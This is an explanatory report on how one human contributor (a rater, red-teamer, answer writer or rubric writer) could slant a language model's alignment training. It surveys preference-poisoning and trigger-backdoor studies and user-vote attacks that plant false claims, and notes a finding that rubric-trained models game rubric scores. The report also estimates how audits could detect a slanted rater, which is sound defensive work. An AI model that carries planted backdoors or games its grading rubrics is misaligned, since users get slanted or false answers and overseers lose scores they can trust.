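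In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) studied the smallest number of labels an attacker must reverse to produce the reward model they want. The attacker is explicitly an annotator, who cannot change the prompts or answers. In their setup, a reward model represents each answer as a few thousand numbers and computes a score from them. If the dataset contains many more comparisons than there are numbers per answer, different sets of false labels can produce the same reward model, and a well-informed attacker can use the smallest set.

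Kusaka and colleagues applied this idea to the attack from *RLHFPoison*, using three models with up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It reduced the number of false labels by 8–13% on one dataset and by 20–30% on a larger one with about 160,000 comparisons, where the attacker still needed at least 5,600. The smaller set of false labels often had less effect. For example, one model's answers became 27% longer instead of 55% longer. The theory assumes that the attacker knows the whole labeled dataset and how the reward model works, so it describes a worst case for the company, not what a typical rater could do.

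Other recent theory suggests that raters are relatively weak attackers. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that someone who reverses labels cannot create new comparisons, and that the effect of a single reversal is hard to predict. Attackers who can add their own examples have more freedom, but *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that even they may need many examples.

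### Promoting an opinion

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment most like ideological steering. They tried to make FLAN-T5 XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, mention a chosen organization or group favorably and, in separate runs, unfavorably. The six targets were Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell.

The researchers added 3,500 comparisons to a public dataset of 349,000, or 1%, and 2,000 to another of 44,000, or just under 5%. Another AI model wrote answers that included the desired opinion. The language model first learned to imitate the preferred answers, including some of the false ones. Then, in each of three rounds, it wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the language model trained on those answers.

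Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the share of answers with the desired opinion kept rising and reached at least 10%. By this standard, 18 of their 24 attacks worked. On the smaller dataset, all six attempts to produce praise did so in at least 95% of answers. Criticism was harder to produce, and in five of the twelve attempts it appeared in at most 3% of answers. On the larger dataset, criticism of the abortion provider Planned Parenthood reached only 1.2%.

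An activist rater would struggle to repeat the successful attacks, because a rater cannot vote for an answer that praises Planned Parenthood if neither answer in the comparison mentions it. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimated that an attacker who could corrupt only the reward model would probably succeed only if the language model already mentioned the target in more than about 5% of its answers. A model might well mention Planned Parenthood that often when people ask about abortion, but not when they ask about cake recipes. A rater might therefore change how the model talks about the organization where it already comes up, but not get the model to praise it in answers about other subjects.

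The successful attacks were also crude. A chatbot that praised Planned Parenthood in nearly every answer would attract attention within hours. A model could praise Planned Parenthood's cancer screening while discouraging users from having abortions, so favoring an organization is different from taking a position on an issue. Baumgärtner and colleagues think their method could produce subtler social biases, but they did not test this.

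The poisoned reward models were about as accurate on honestly labeled comparisons as the clean ones. On the smaller dataset, both were right about 72% of the time. A company that checked only overall accuracy would have no reason to suspect a problem.

### Secret triggers

A *backdoor* is a behavior that a model shows only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in the prompt. Many poisoning experiments plant backdoors because they are easy to measure and can leave the model's behavior otherwise normal.

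*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that DPO is much easier to attack than RLHF with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm for RLHF's last stage. The researchers used a dataset of 42,537 comparisons and three models with about seven billion parameters each. To poison an example, they added a trigger to the prompt and reversed the label. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or about 212 examples, was enough to make the DPO-trained models give harmful answers when the trigger appeared. They compare this with the figure of at least 4% for PPO from the earlier research on universal jailbreak backdoors.

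Most of this difference seems to come from how the attackers chose their examples. Pathmanathan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of Llama 2 7B's answers on a five-point scale. After five passes through the data, poisoning a selected 0.5% of it produced a score of 3.4. Poisoning a random 0.5% produced 2.3, no higher than with 0.1%, and it took a random 4% to reach 3.4. Without selection, DPO needed about as much poisoned data as PPO. In the earlier PPO research, selecting examples had not helped the attack. DPO may be more vulnerable to an attacker who can choose from the whole dataset, but these results give little reason to think it is more vulnerable to a rater.

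Selecting the examples also required access to a similar model trained on honest data. The best examples for Llama 2 7B were almost entirely different from those for the other two models, so an attacker who chose them using the wrong model would have gained little.

Attacks without a trigger were much harder. To make a model generally more harmful, attackers had to reverse a carefully chosen 25% of the labels to match the effect of reversing 50% at random. An activist wouldn't want a secret trigger phrase, because the aim is to influence everyone who asks about abortion. But a change confined to one subject is probably easier to make than a general one. The words "abortion" and "pregnant" could work a little like a trigger, except that honest raters would also label examples containing them.

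Vulnerability to these attacks also varies widely between models. *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models with DPO on data in which 3% of the examples contained a trigger and a preferred answer that mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, with the mention inserted by another AI model. Averaged across the four subjects, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by 82 percentage points in the most vulnerable model and by less than one point in the least vulnerable.

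Larger models were not reliably more resistant to poisoning. Poisoning raised mentions of Trump by 96 points in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 but by only 2 points in the 13-billion-parameter version. In Qwen 2.5, it raised them by 2 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 84 points in the 14-billion-parameter one. Any one of these results is therefore a poor guide to how a company's current model would respond. Fu and colleagues counted only whether the model mentioned Trump, not whether the mentions were favorable.

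They then varied the share of poisoned data, and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly in a straight line with that share. For Trump and the model Qwen 1.5 14B, they fitted the equation

ln *f* = 182.42*r* − 5.82,

where *f* is the share of answers that mention Trump and *r* is the poisoned share of the data. With no poisoned data, the equation gives 0.3% of answers. With 0.1% poisoned it gives 0.36%, with 1% it gives 1.8%, and with 3% it gives 71%. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model, but on this curve very small amounts do very little and the effect grows explosively later. A rater with 0.1% of the data would have achieved almost nothing in this test, even with a trigger.

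In another test, they added a trigger to 5% of the examples and reversed their labels to make the models worse. When the trigger appeared, helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, while truthfulness scores fell by 2 to 20. This is mildly reassuring about the abortion task, in which an activist has to make the model say something false.

### One user's votes

Users have even less control over training than raters do, but they can choose their own prompts. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user with no special access could change what a chatbot told everyone else. They simulated a company that regularly retrains its chatbot on users' upvotes and downvotes.

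The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give either a true statement or a false one, then upvotes the false one when it appears. In one experiment, the false statement was that a "wag", an animal the researchers invented, lives in the African jungle. The attacker puts the false claim in the prompt but never writes the model's answer. When the researchers tested whether models would follow such prompts, two small models gave the false statement 47% and 68% of the time.

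The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and KTO, a training method that uses votes on single answers instead of comparisons. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 were the attacker's, a number of votes that one determined person could cast in a few days. The other 1,800 came from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users' feedback.

After training the model, the researchers asked it about wags without mentioning a coin. On multiple-choice questions, it chose the false claim 51% of the time, up from 5%. The rate rose to 65% when the attacker's prompts had also included the question "What is a Wag?". The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed.

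The attack also worked with false financial news, such as a claim that the stock market had dropped 9%. The model chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack and 81% of the time afterward. When the researchers mixed 100 false votes with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, so dilution offered little protection in this test.

But the false claims mostly failed to carry over to ordinary conversation. When the researchers asked open-ended questions about wags or the stock market, the model went back to its original answers, even when as many as 2,000 of 5,000 votes were false. It took 5,000 false votes out of 10,000 for false claims to appear in 16% of its answers. Since people rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, the open-ended tests are a much better measure of the danger to users.

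Insecure code was an exception. With only 200 false votes, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of the programs it wrote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it can already do than to make it adopt a new claim that contradicts what it has learned. If they are right, an activist could more easily make a chatbot sound more discouraging about abortion than make it misstate the law.

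The effect was also much weaker with DPO. The researchers report 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. They call this comparable to the KTO result, but it is far below 51% or 65%. They also did not attack a real company's chatbot, and they note that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate.

### Does the number of false labels matter, or their share?

Larger datasets make poisoning harder if an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data, but not if a fixed number of samples is enough. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, then the largest experiment of its kind.

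Researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the training text, they hid documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on every model with 250, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

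These documents resembled web text rather than raters' judgments, but Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in a later stage of training, where companies do use contractors' work. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful questions when a trigger was present and to refuse otherwise. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

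However, the extra clean data consisted of harmless requests and answers. For harmful questions, the researchers always included one honest refusal for every poisoned answer, so half of those answers were poisoned regardless of the dataset's size. None of the honest examples contained the trigger. The experiment shows that adding unrelated data does little to weaken an attack, but it did not test what happens when more people give honest answers to the same questions.

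Hillel and colleagues explain their result in a similar way. They suspect that ordinary feedback doesn't cancel the false votes because it is about other things.

For preference labels, the effect of adding honest labels probably depends on which ones a company adds. In the earlier example, a rater supplied 200 of a company's 2,000 labels on abortion law. Adding a million comparisons of cake recipes should leave that rater's influence about the same. Doubling the 1,800 honest labels on abortion law would cut the rater's share of the topic from 10% to about 5%. This is an inference from the Bradley–Terry arithmetic, not an experimental result. The preference experiments that varied the amount of poisoned data mostly kept the dataset the same size, so the number and share of poisoned labels rose together.

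### From the laboratory to a rater

The table lists the approximate number of false examples used to produce the main preference and voting results, and what the attacker could do that an ordinary rater can't.

| Experiment | False examples | What an ordinary rater could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 90 | Search the whole dataset |
| Hillel and colleagues | 100–200 | Write the prompts |
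| Pathmanathan and colleagues | 212 | Search the whole dataset and add a trigger |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 2,000–3,500 | Supply the answers |
| Fu and colleagues | 4,800 | Supply the answers and add a trigger |
| Kusaka and colleagues, larger dataset | 5,600–6,400 | Search the whole dataset |
| *RLHFPoison* | 16,500 | Search the whole dataset |

On Ouyang and colleagues' team in 2022, each contractor ranked answers to about 825 prompts on average. One such contractor could therefore produce any of the three smallest numbers of false labels in the table, while the largest would take about 20 contractors. But only about nine of each contractor's prompts asked for a moral judgment. An activist on that team would have run out of relevant tasks long before reaching 90 or 200 false labels, although a lawyer who grades legal answers every week could reach either number.

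Raters also lack the information that made the smallest attacks possible. Wu and colleagues tested attackers who knew only part of the data and found that their success fell fairly slowly as their knowledge decreased, but these tests involved simulated robots and video games, not language models. In the DPO experiments, attackers who chose their examples at random needed about eight times as many to get the same effect. Raters can lie on every task about their subject, so their choices aren't random, but they can't exchange a useless task for a better one.

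Companies also train their models further, and Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. They did not test whether their attacks would survive the full training that a commercial chatbot receives. They note that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply training data, but say researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning the web. None of these experiments included a manager who might notice a strange pattern of votes and remove the person responsible.

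The experiments may understate the danger in one respect. Researchers usually look for large, obvious effects, while an activist might be satisfied with a small one. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted their attempt to turn a model against refugees as a failure on the smaller dataset because criticism appeared in only 1.9% of its answers to general questions. Most of those questions presumably had nothing to do with refugees. Someone who opposes immigration might consider that rate a great success in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

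### The experiment that would help most

Researchers could get much closer to the real situation by simulating a team of raters. They would collect honest comparisons of plain and discouraging answers to questions about abortion, mix them with comparisons on many other subjects, and assign the tasks at random to simulated raters. One rater would always vote for the discouraging answer. The researchers would then train a large, recent model on the results, using both RLHF and DPO, and give it the later training that a commercial chatbot normally gets.

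Afterward, they would ask the model new, open-ended questions about abortion. Judges with different views, not knowing which model wrote each answer, would mark the discouraging ones. According to the earlier arithmetic, an activist with 1% of the topic's labels could raise the share of discouraging answers from 50% to 55% if honest raters are evenly split. The judges would need to read about 1,600 answers from each model to have a good chance of detecting a change that small. The researchers would also need to repeat the training several times with and without the activist, because two honestly trained models can differ by chance. Separate questions about the statute would show whether lying about facts is harder than changing the tone.

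The researchers should also keep the activist's labels the same while doubling the number of cake recipes in one test and the number of honest labels on abortion in another. If only the extra abortion labels reduced the tilt, a company could protect a sensitive subject by collecting more judgments on it, and the total size of its workforce would matter much less.

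## What red-teamers and writers of answers and rubrics can influence

A rater who compares answers can only choose between texts that a model has already written. Among other contractors, red-teamers affect which failures a company notices, answer writers supply text for the model to imitate, and rubric writers set the criteria by which another model grades it. One slanted rubric could probably change a model more than one rater's votes could, but a colleague can also read the rubric and object.

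### What red-teamers can draw attention to

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company works with outside red-teamers. OpenAI's staff choose the first subjects to test, which can include elections or religious bias. They may then give red-teamers specific risks to look for or let them explore freely. Red-teamers record each prompt with the model's output, assign it to a category and rate the risk, for instance as low, medium or high. Staff decide whether the output breaks a policy, whether they need a new policy and how to change the model.

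Inventing a failure would be risky, because staff can try the same prompt. Models' answers vary, so failing to reproduce it once wouldn't expose a lie, but staff would probably ignore a failure they couldn't reproduce in fifty attempts.

Exaggerating a real failure is safer than inventing one. Suppose a red-teamer who supports abortion rights gets the model to say that many women regret their abortions. The red-teamer thinks the risk is low but marks it as high, hoping that staff will deal with it first. Staff can confirm what the model wrote, but they can't look up how serious it is. Exaggeration is therefore probably more common than invention, although nobody seems to have measured either.

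A red-teamer can also mislead a company by leaving things out. In an invented example, a company asks an advocate for Christians to test whether a model writes insulting jokes about religious groups, and to report every failure. She makes 100 requests about Christians and 100 about Muslims, and the model writes 12 insulting jokes about each group. She reports only the 12 about Christians. Staff can reproduce all 12. If they rely on her report, they may train the model to refuse jokes about Christians but not about Muslims.

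This is misreporting because the company asked for every failure. If it had let her test whatever she liked and she had asked only about Christians, she would have been honest, but the company would have received the same 12 reports. In either case, staff could discover the problem by rerunning her prompts with "Muslims" in place of "Christians".

Staff have more trouble noticing when a red-teamer leaves out a whole type of failure, because they have no prompt to rerun and must rely on somebody else finding it. If four other people test the same subject and each has a 30% chance of finding the failure, the chance that they all miss it is 0.7⁴ = 24%. If the advocate is the only specialist, perhaps nobody else will look.

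Companies can't solve this by excluding people who have a personal stake, because those people may notice failures that others miss. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming methods, points out that people's backgrounds affect what they find objectionable, and that an unrepresentative team can leave risks undetected. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) recruited people associated with regional universities in South Korea to look for bias against their own group. The participants quickly developed sophisticated attacks once one had worked. Of the 20, 14 said that 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop, which shows an enthusiasm that is useful to a company but that an activist would also have.

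A few enthusiasts can also produce most of a red team's attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes an early Anthropic project in which about 50 of some 300 crowdworkers produced around 80% of the attacks. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024), Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues note that the same crowdworkers both provoked the model and judged how harmful its answers were. They also warn that outsiders have little opportunity to study commercial red teams, so it is hard to know whether companies now check such judgments more carefully.

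One red-teamer's report could lead to a permanent test on the subject they chose, because OpenAI bases some automated tests on red-teamers' prompts and can repeat those tests on later models. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 write more prompts like the red-teamers' own. OpenAI's staff would still decide whether to create a test and what the model should do to pass it.

### The Sora protest

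On November 26, 2024, artists testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, let the public use it without releasing the model itself. *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024) reports that they did this through Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, where they also published an open letter to "corporate AI overlords".

The artists wrote that OpenAI had promised to make them "early testers, red teamers and creative partners" but was using them for publicity, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists*. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* reports that they also objected to hundreds of artists working unpaid for a company worth $150 billion. OpenAI shut down access within a few hours and said that participation was voluntary.

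The protest shows that people with strong grievances can be inside a testing program. But the artists said they realized only after joining that OpenAI was exploiting them, so they are more like raters who develop a motive on the job than like infiltrators. They also protested openly, and there is no sign that they gave OpenAI false feedback.

Critics of the industry can also get this work, as the New Zealand writer did. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) reports that Zach Robertson, a Stanford doctoral student studying the ethics of data annotation, signed up to write test questions for ChatGPT at $100 an hour. He wanted to experience the work himself, and nothing suggests that he did it dishonestly.

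### Answers for the model to imitate

Someone who writes example answers can write one that suits their cause instead of waiting for the model to produce it. Asked about the abortion statute, they could give the fifteen-week limit and the health exception correctly, then add two paragraphs about adoption. If the guidelines call for a neutral answer and the writer knows this one isn't neutral, they are misreporting even though every sentence is true.

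A few such answers can have broad effects when the model trains on nothing else. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 200 answers to economics questions. One version of the answers leaned right and another leaned left. The researchers had checked that the answers were factually defensible, and both versions passed OpenAI's automated screening. After training, the model's answers on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, moved in the same political direction as the economics answers. On a political scale from 0 to 1, the average change was 0.19 to the right or 0.17 to the left.

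Fifty answers about workplace policy, written in the style of a diversity consultant, moved the model 0.15 to the left. At half an hour per answer, one person could write that many in 25 hours.

But one contractor's answers would normally be a small part of the training data. When Graham and colleagues mixed the economics answers with an equal amount of neutral material, the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, and the right-leaning one stayed clearly shifted in only two of ten subject areas. The experiment didn't test a share as small as one contractor's, which would have averaged about 2.5% on Ouyang and colleagues' team. The effect was also weaker in Gemma-3, a smaller model. A company would usually follow this stage with RLHF, which might strengthen or weaken the slant.

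### One criterion, many grades

Each criterion in a rubric is worth some number of points. A grading model decides which criteria an answer meets, adds up their points and divides the total by the maximum. Suppose a rubric for the abortion question gives five points for stating the fifteen-week limit and five for mentioning the health exception. Then suppose an activist adds a criterion worth three points, "encourages the user to consider alternatives".

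A plain, accurate answer now scores 10 out of 13, or 77%, while an equally accurate but discouraging answer scores 100%. If a company trains a model to get high scores on this rubric, the discouraging answer wins every comparison between the two kinds. No other rater votes on these comparisons, so the rubric writer's influence isn't diluted the way one rater's is when many raters compare answers.

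*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that even superficial features, such as a rubric's order, can distort grading models' scores. This supports the concern only indirectly, because reordering a rubric does not give it a political slant.

In HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers, one criterion can affect the grading of many answers. The test has 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians in 60 countries helped develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, count 49,184 criteria that belong to particular questions, or about 188 per physician. Another 34 criteria are shared between questions and are used 8,053 times in total.

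A shared criterion therefore applies to about 237 conversations on average, nearly 5% of the test. But HealthBench calls these "consensus" criteria, and presumably one physician couldn't have added one alone. An activist could more easily slant a criterion for a single question, but that would affect much less of the test. Other rubrics fall in between, such as those in *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), a test of financial work, which each cover six tasks.

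The writer of a criterion may also matter more than the person who applies it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed about 61,000 judgments by physicians on whether answers met shared criteria. The criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in these judgments, while the physician's identity explained only 2.4%. This evidence is only suggestive, because some criteria are harder to meet than others.

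Rubric writers may have little job security, but their rubrics can stay in use after they leave. In an account excerpted by Longreads, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes losing work on seven projects between February and April 2026, sometimes while she was still typing rubrics. Mercor, in its job listing *Rubrics Writer / Auditor is no longer accepting applications*, promises designers that their standards will "become the rubric that frontier AI is graded against".

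### What a rubric leaves out

An activist could also slant a rubric by leaving out a criterion. Without the one about the health exception, answer A, which mentions the exception, and answer B, which denies that it exists, would both get full marks.

Rubrics already miss many serious errors without anybody intending it. Farrow and colleagues used language models to insert a single error into medical answers, then graded the original and altered versions with the same rubric. In one example, the altered answer recommended a hundred times the safe dose and got nearly the same score. Clinicians reviewed a sample, and in about 80% of their judgments the error would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Yet on HealthBench the two versions most often tied. Counting each tie as half a success, the original scored higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

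Training can make such gaps worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models trained on rubric scores improved on the listed criteria but became less precise, relevant and concise. AI judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while similar judges not given it preferred the original. An activist who left out a criterion for neutrality might therefore get a less neutral model, but only if something else in the rubric pushed the model away from neutrality.

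Even when a rubric includes a criterion, a grading model can overlook part of it. In a case study in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), 36% of the grading errors came from giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. If a single criterion asked for both the fifteen-week limit and the health exception, answer B might pass just by stating the limit.

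### Whether anyone would notice

A slanted criterion is much easier to question than a slanted vote. Anyone who reads the criterion "encourages the user to consider alternatives" can ask why it is there, but a vote for the more discouraging of two answers might just reflect that answer's better grammar.

Reviewers do read rubrics, at least for published tests. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 19,356 criteria for judging answers on law and finance. A second expert edited each author's work, and independent experts later agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. If that rate held throughout, they would have disputed roughly 1,200. For *Xpertbench* (2026), at least one more expert also reviewed every rubric, and senior experts checked about 30% of the tasks. Companies may be less careful with private rubrics that they use only for training.

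Even a careful reviewer could mistake a slanted criterion for a clumsy one. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, asked five AI judges to look for flaws in 1,135 physician-written criteria from a later version of HealthBench. For 55.9% of the criteria, a majority of the judges said the criterion graded the wrong thing, made a false assumption or was needlessly strict. The judges often disagreed, so this figure is rough, but if it is roughly right, an activist's criterion would be one of hundreds of questionable ones.

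Innocent drafting choices can also change scores considerably. When Dixit and Hosseini split criteria that asked for "at least one of the following" into separate items, scores on the affected conversations fell by as much as 15.9 points, but the ranking of the six models they compared didn't change. A company that watched only the rankings wouldn't notice a change like this.

The table ranks the jobs by how much one person could plausibly change and by how easily a colleague could see the slant, where 1 is the highest.

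| Job | Reach | Visibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rubrics | 1 | 1 | One criterion can grade many answers, but anyone can read it |
| Writing answers | 2 | 3 | The model imitates the text, and true statements can be slanted |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 2 | Staff can reproduce a failure and choose the remedy |
| Comparing answers | 4 | 4 | Other votes dilute each one, and a vote gives no reason |

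Both rankings are inferences, because no experiment has compared the same activist in all four jobs. The order would change in some companies. For example, a lawyer who makes most of the comparisons on abortion law could have more influence than someone who writes a rubric for one question. The visibility ranking also covers only what people submit. A missing criterion or an unreported failure may be harder to notice than a false vote, which leaves a record.

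## What guidelines and review would catch

Companies' two main defenses against a rater who lies for a cause are labeling guidelines, which narrow the range of acceptable answers, and reviewers, who check whether raters have followed them. These should catch most persistent lies about facts, such as false votes on the abortion statute, but they are much weaker where the guidelines leave emphasis or tone to the rater's judgment. A check of a rater's overall record will also almost never reveal a slant on one subject.

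### How much room the rules leave

In February 2023, after users complained that ChatGPT was politically biased, OpenAI published some of its instructions to raters, whom it called reviewers. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) explains that the company could not foresee every prompt, so it wrote guidance for a few categories of output. The guidance ranged from specific instructions, such as "do not complete requests for illegal content", to much looser ones, such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". Reviewers were not to favor any political group and could raise questions about the rules at weekly meetings.

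The instructions had a section on "culture war" topics, including abortion. *‘I can’t answer that’* (Kopytoff, 2023) reports that ChatGPT could write an argument for using more fossil fuels but was not to argue for genocide or terrorist attacks in its own voice. On those topics, it could only describe the arguments that historical people and movements had made. A rater who rewarded an answer in favor of terrorism would break a rule that any colleague could apply.

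OpenAI has since written a much longer set of rules, the Model Spec, first published in May 2024. OpenAI said in *Introducing the Model Spec* that it intended to use the document as guidelines for the AI trainers who work on RLHF. In the October 2025 version, how much freedom a rater has depends on the question.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls for evidence from reliable sources on factual questions. If a user asks how late in pregnancy abortion is legal, an answer that denies the law's health exception is wrong, whatever the rater thinks of abortion. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should usually describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. A reviewer can therefore see that a rater who prefers an answer declaring abortion morally wrong is also breaking the rules.

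Suppose a user asks for the main arguments for and against legal abortion. The model should give the strongest arguments for each position and divide its attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". One answer gives the two sides equal space, and another gives opponents twice as much. A rater could defend preferring either answer by citing public opinion in the user's state or in the whole country, and a rater who was lying would give the same defense as a sincere partisan.

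OpenAI's worked examples reduce raters' freedom a little. One approved answer about raising taxes on the wealthy has a paragraph for and a paragraph against. A rejected answer about getting a dog favors shelters over breeders, and OpenAI comments that its "overly moralistic tone" might alienate some users. But an activist could learn from these examples to justify a false rating by calling any answer they dislike moralistic.

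These rules also weaken an example from the earlier arithmetic, in which honest raters were evenly split between a plain answer about abortion and one that gently discouraged it. OpenAI forbids the model to steer users toward an agenda of its own, including by "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". Honest raters who notice the discouragement should vote against that answer, so an activist would need a much larger share of the topic's labels to change the result. The activist would do better with answers slanted too subtly for most colleagues to notice, but those also change the model less.

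Later versions of the guidelines may leave raters less discretion on some questions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on August 18, 2026 clarified how models should handle false premises. If a user asks why their state allows no exceptions when it does allow one, a clear rule would make it harder for a rater to justify rewarding an answer that accepts the mistake. But some discretion will remain. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that models often face questions with "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree".

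It is also unclear how much of the Model Spec a given rater sees. The passages Cox quotes from Project Lily's guides are about being helpful, clear and warm, and when to escalate a task, but the guides may cover politics elsewhere.

### How companies can check a rater

The simplest check is to give the same task to a second rater, who doesn't see the first rater's answer, and compare the two. A single disagreement is weak evidence of deliberate misreporting, because raters doing their best often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, which means they differed on more than a quarter of comparisons. Even the researchers on an earlier text-summarization project agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

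Screening raters before hiring them doesn't solve the problem. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether applicants were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and could spot harmful answers, but an activist might do very well on that test. A separate group of contractors who had not taken it agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than those who had.

Companies can also mix in test tasks whose right answers they already know. These catch carelessness well but can easily miss an activist. Suppose one task in 20 is a test and 2% of the tests concern abortion. A rater who does 1,000 tasks gets 50 tests, one of them about abortion. An activist who fails that one and passes the others still scores 98%. The company would need many more tests on sensitive subjects, and even then an activist could answer honestly whenever a question had a clear answer and slant only the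 rest.

A third check is to have someone read the rating and the rater's written comments. Internal documents that Cox obtained in September 2026 describe contractors on OpenAI projects reviewing other contractors' work this way. The reported concern was raters who use AI, and the signs included repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI text and suspiciously fast work. Reviewers were to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They could not use AI-detection software, which the documents called unreliable, and were not to tell raters what had made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

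That last instruction would also help find political slant, but the listed signs would not, because an activist who writes their own comments at a normal speed shows none of them.

This doesn't show that nobody checks for slant. Cox was investigating why contractors had lost their jobs for using AI, so the article concentrates on documents about that. OpenAI or its suppliers could use software to look for political patterns, or give the job to staff whom raters never meet. Outsiders don't know how many tasks get a second rating or whether test items cover political subjects. They also don't know whether anyone compares a rater's record on one subject with the same person's record on everything else, which may be the most useful check.

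### Why audits need to look at one topic at a time

Suppose a rater normally agrees with colleagues 73% of the time, but lies so often about abortion that agreement on that topic falls to 43%. If abortion makes up 2% of the rater's tasks, overall agreement falls by 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points, to 72.4%.

A standard formula gives the number of double-rated items a company needs to detect a fall of this size:

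*n* = 7.85 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the normal rate of agreement and *d* is the fall, both written as fractions. The number 7.85 comes from two common choices. The company accepts a 5% chance of flagging a rater whose agreement is really normal, and wants an 80% chance of catching one whose agreement has really fallen.

For the rater's whole record, *d* is 0.006, so

*n* = 7.85 × 0.73 × 0.27 / 0.006² ≈ 43,000.

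One person working full-time at two tasks an hour would need more than ten years to complete 43,000 tasks, which is also more prompts than Ouyang and colleagues' whole team ranked. A company that checked only overall agreement would almost never catch this rater.

If the company audits abortion alone, *d* is 0.30 and

*n* = 7.85 × 0.73 × 0.27 / 0.30² ≈ 17.

The formula is rough for samples this small, and a sample of 20 would be safer. But a rater would have about 17 abortion tasks after doing 850 tasks in all, which is slightly more than the average contractor on Ouyang and colleagues' team did. The company also doesn't have to plan the audit in advance, because it can send old tasks to a second rater.

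The contractor who admitted to sabotage should be much easier to catch from the overall record than an activist who is honest about everything except abortion. Someone who chooses at random between two answers agrees with colleagues half the time, a fall of 23 points on every topic, which takes about 29 double-rated items to detect.

Topic audits that check many raters on many topics produce false alarms. If a company checks 300 raters on 50 topics, about 750 of the 15,000 checks will cross the 5% threshold by chance even if everyone is honest, half of them because agreement looks unusually low. To expect only about one such false alarm across all the checks, the company would need nearly 50 double-rated items per rater and topic instead of 17. Auditing a few sensitive subjects thoroughly would be cheaper.

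However, somebody has to choose those subjects. Abortion is an obvious choice in the United States, but an auditor might not think of fish welfare or a border dispute between two countries where the company has no office.

### When honest raters are divided

The example assumes that honest raters agree about abortion as often as about everything else. On divisive questions they may agree less, which would make an activist harder to find. The table assumes that an activist always votes for the discouraging answer, while each honest rater independently chooses it with the same probability in every comparison. It applies the formula to different values of that probability. The last row is more like the factual task, where honest raters choose the false answer only by mistake.

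| Honest raters choose the activist's answer | Two honest raters agree | Activist and an honest rater agree | Double-rated items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |
| 40% | 52% | 40% | 136 |
| 30% | 58% | 30% | 24 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 5% | A few |

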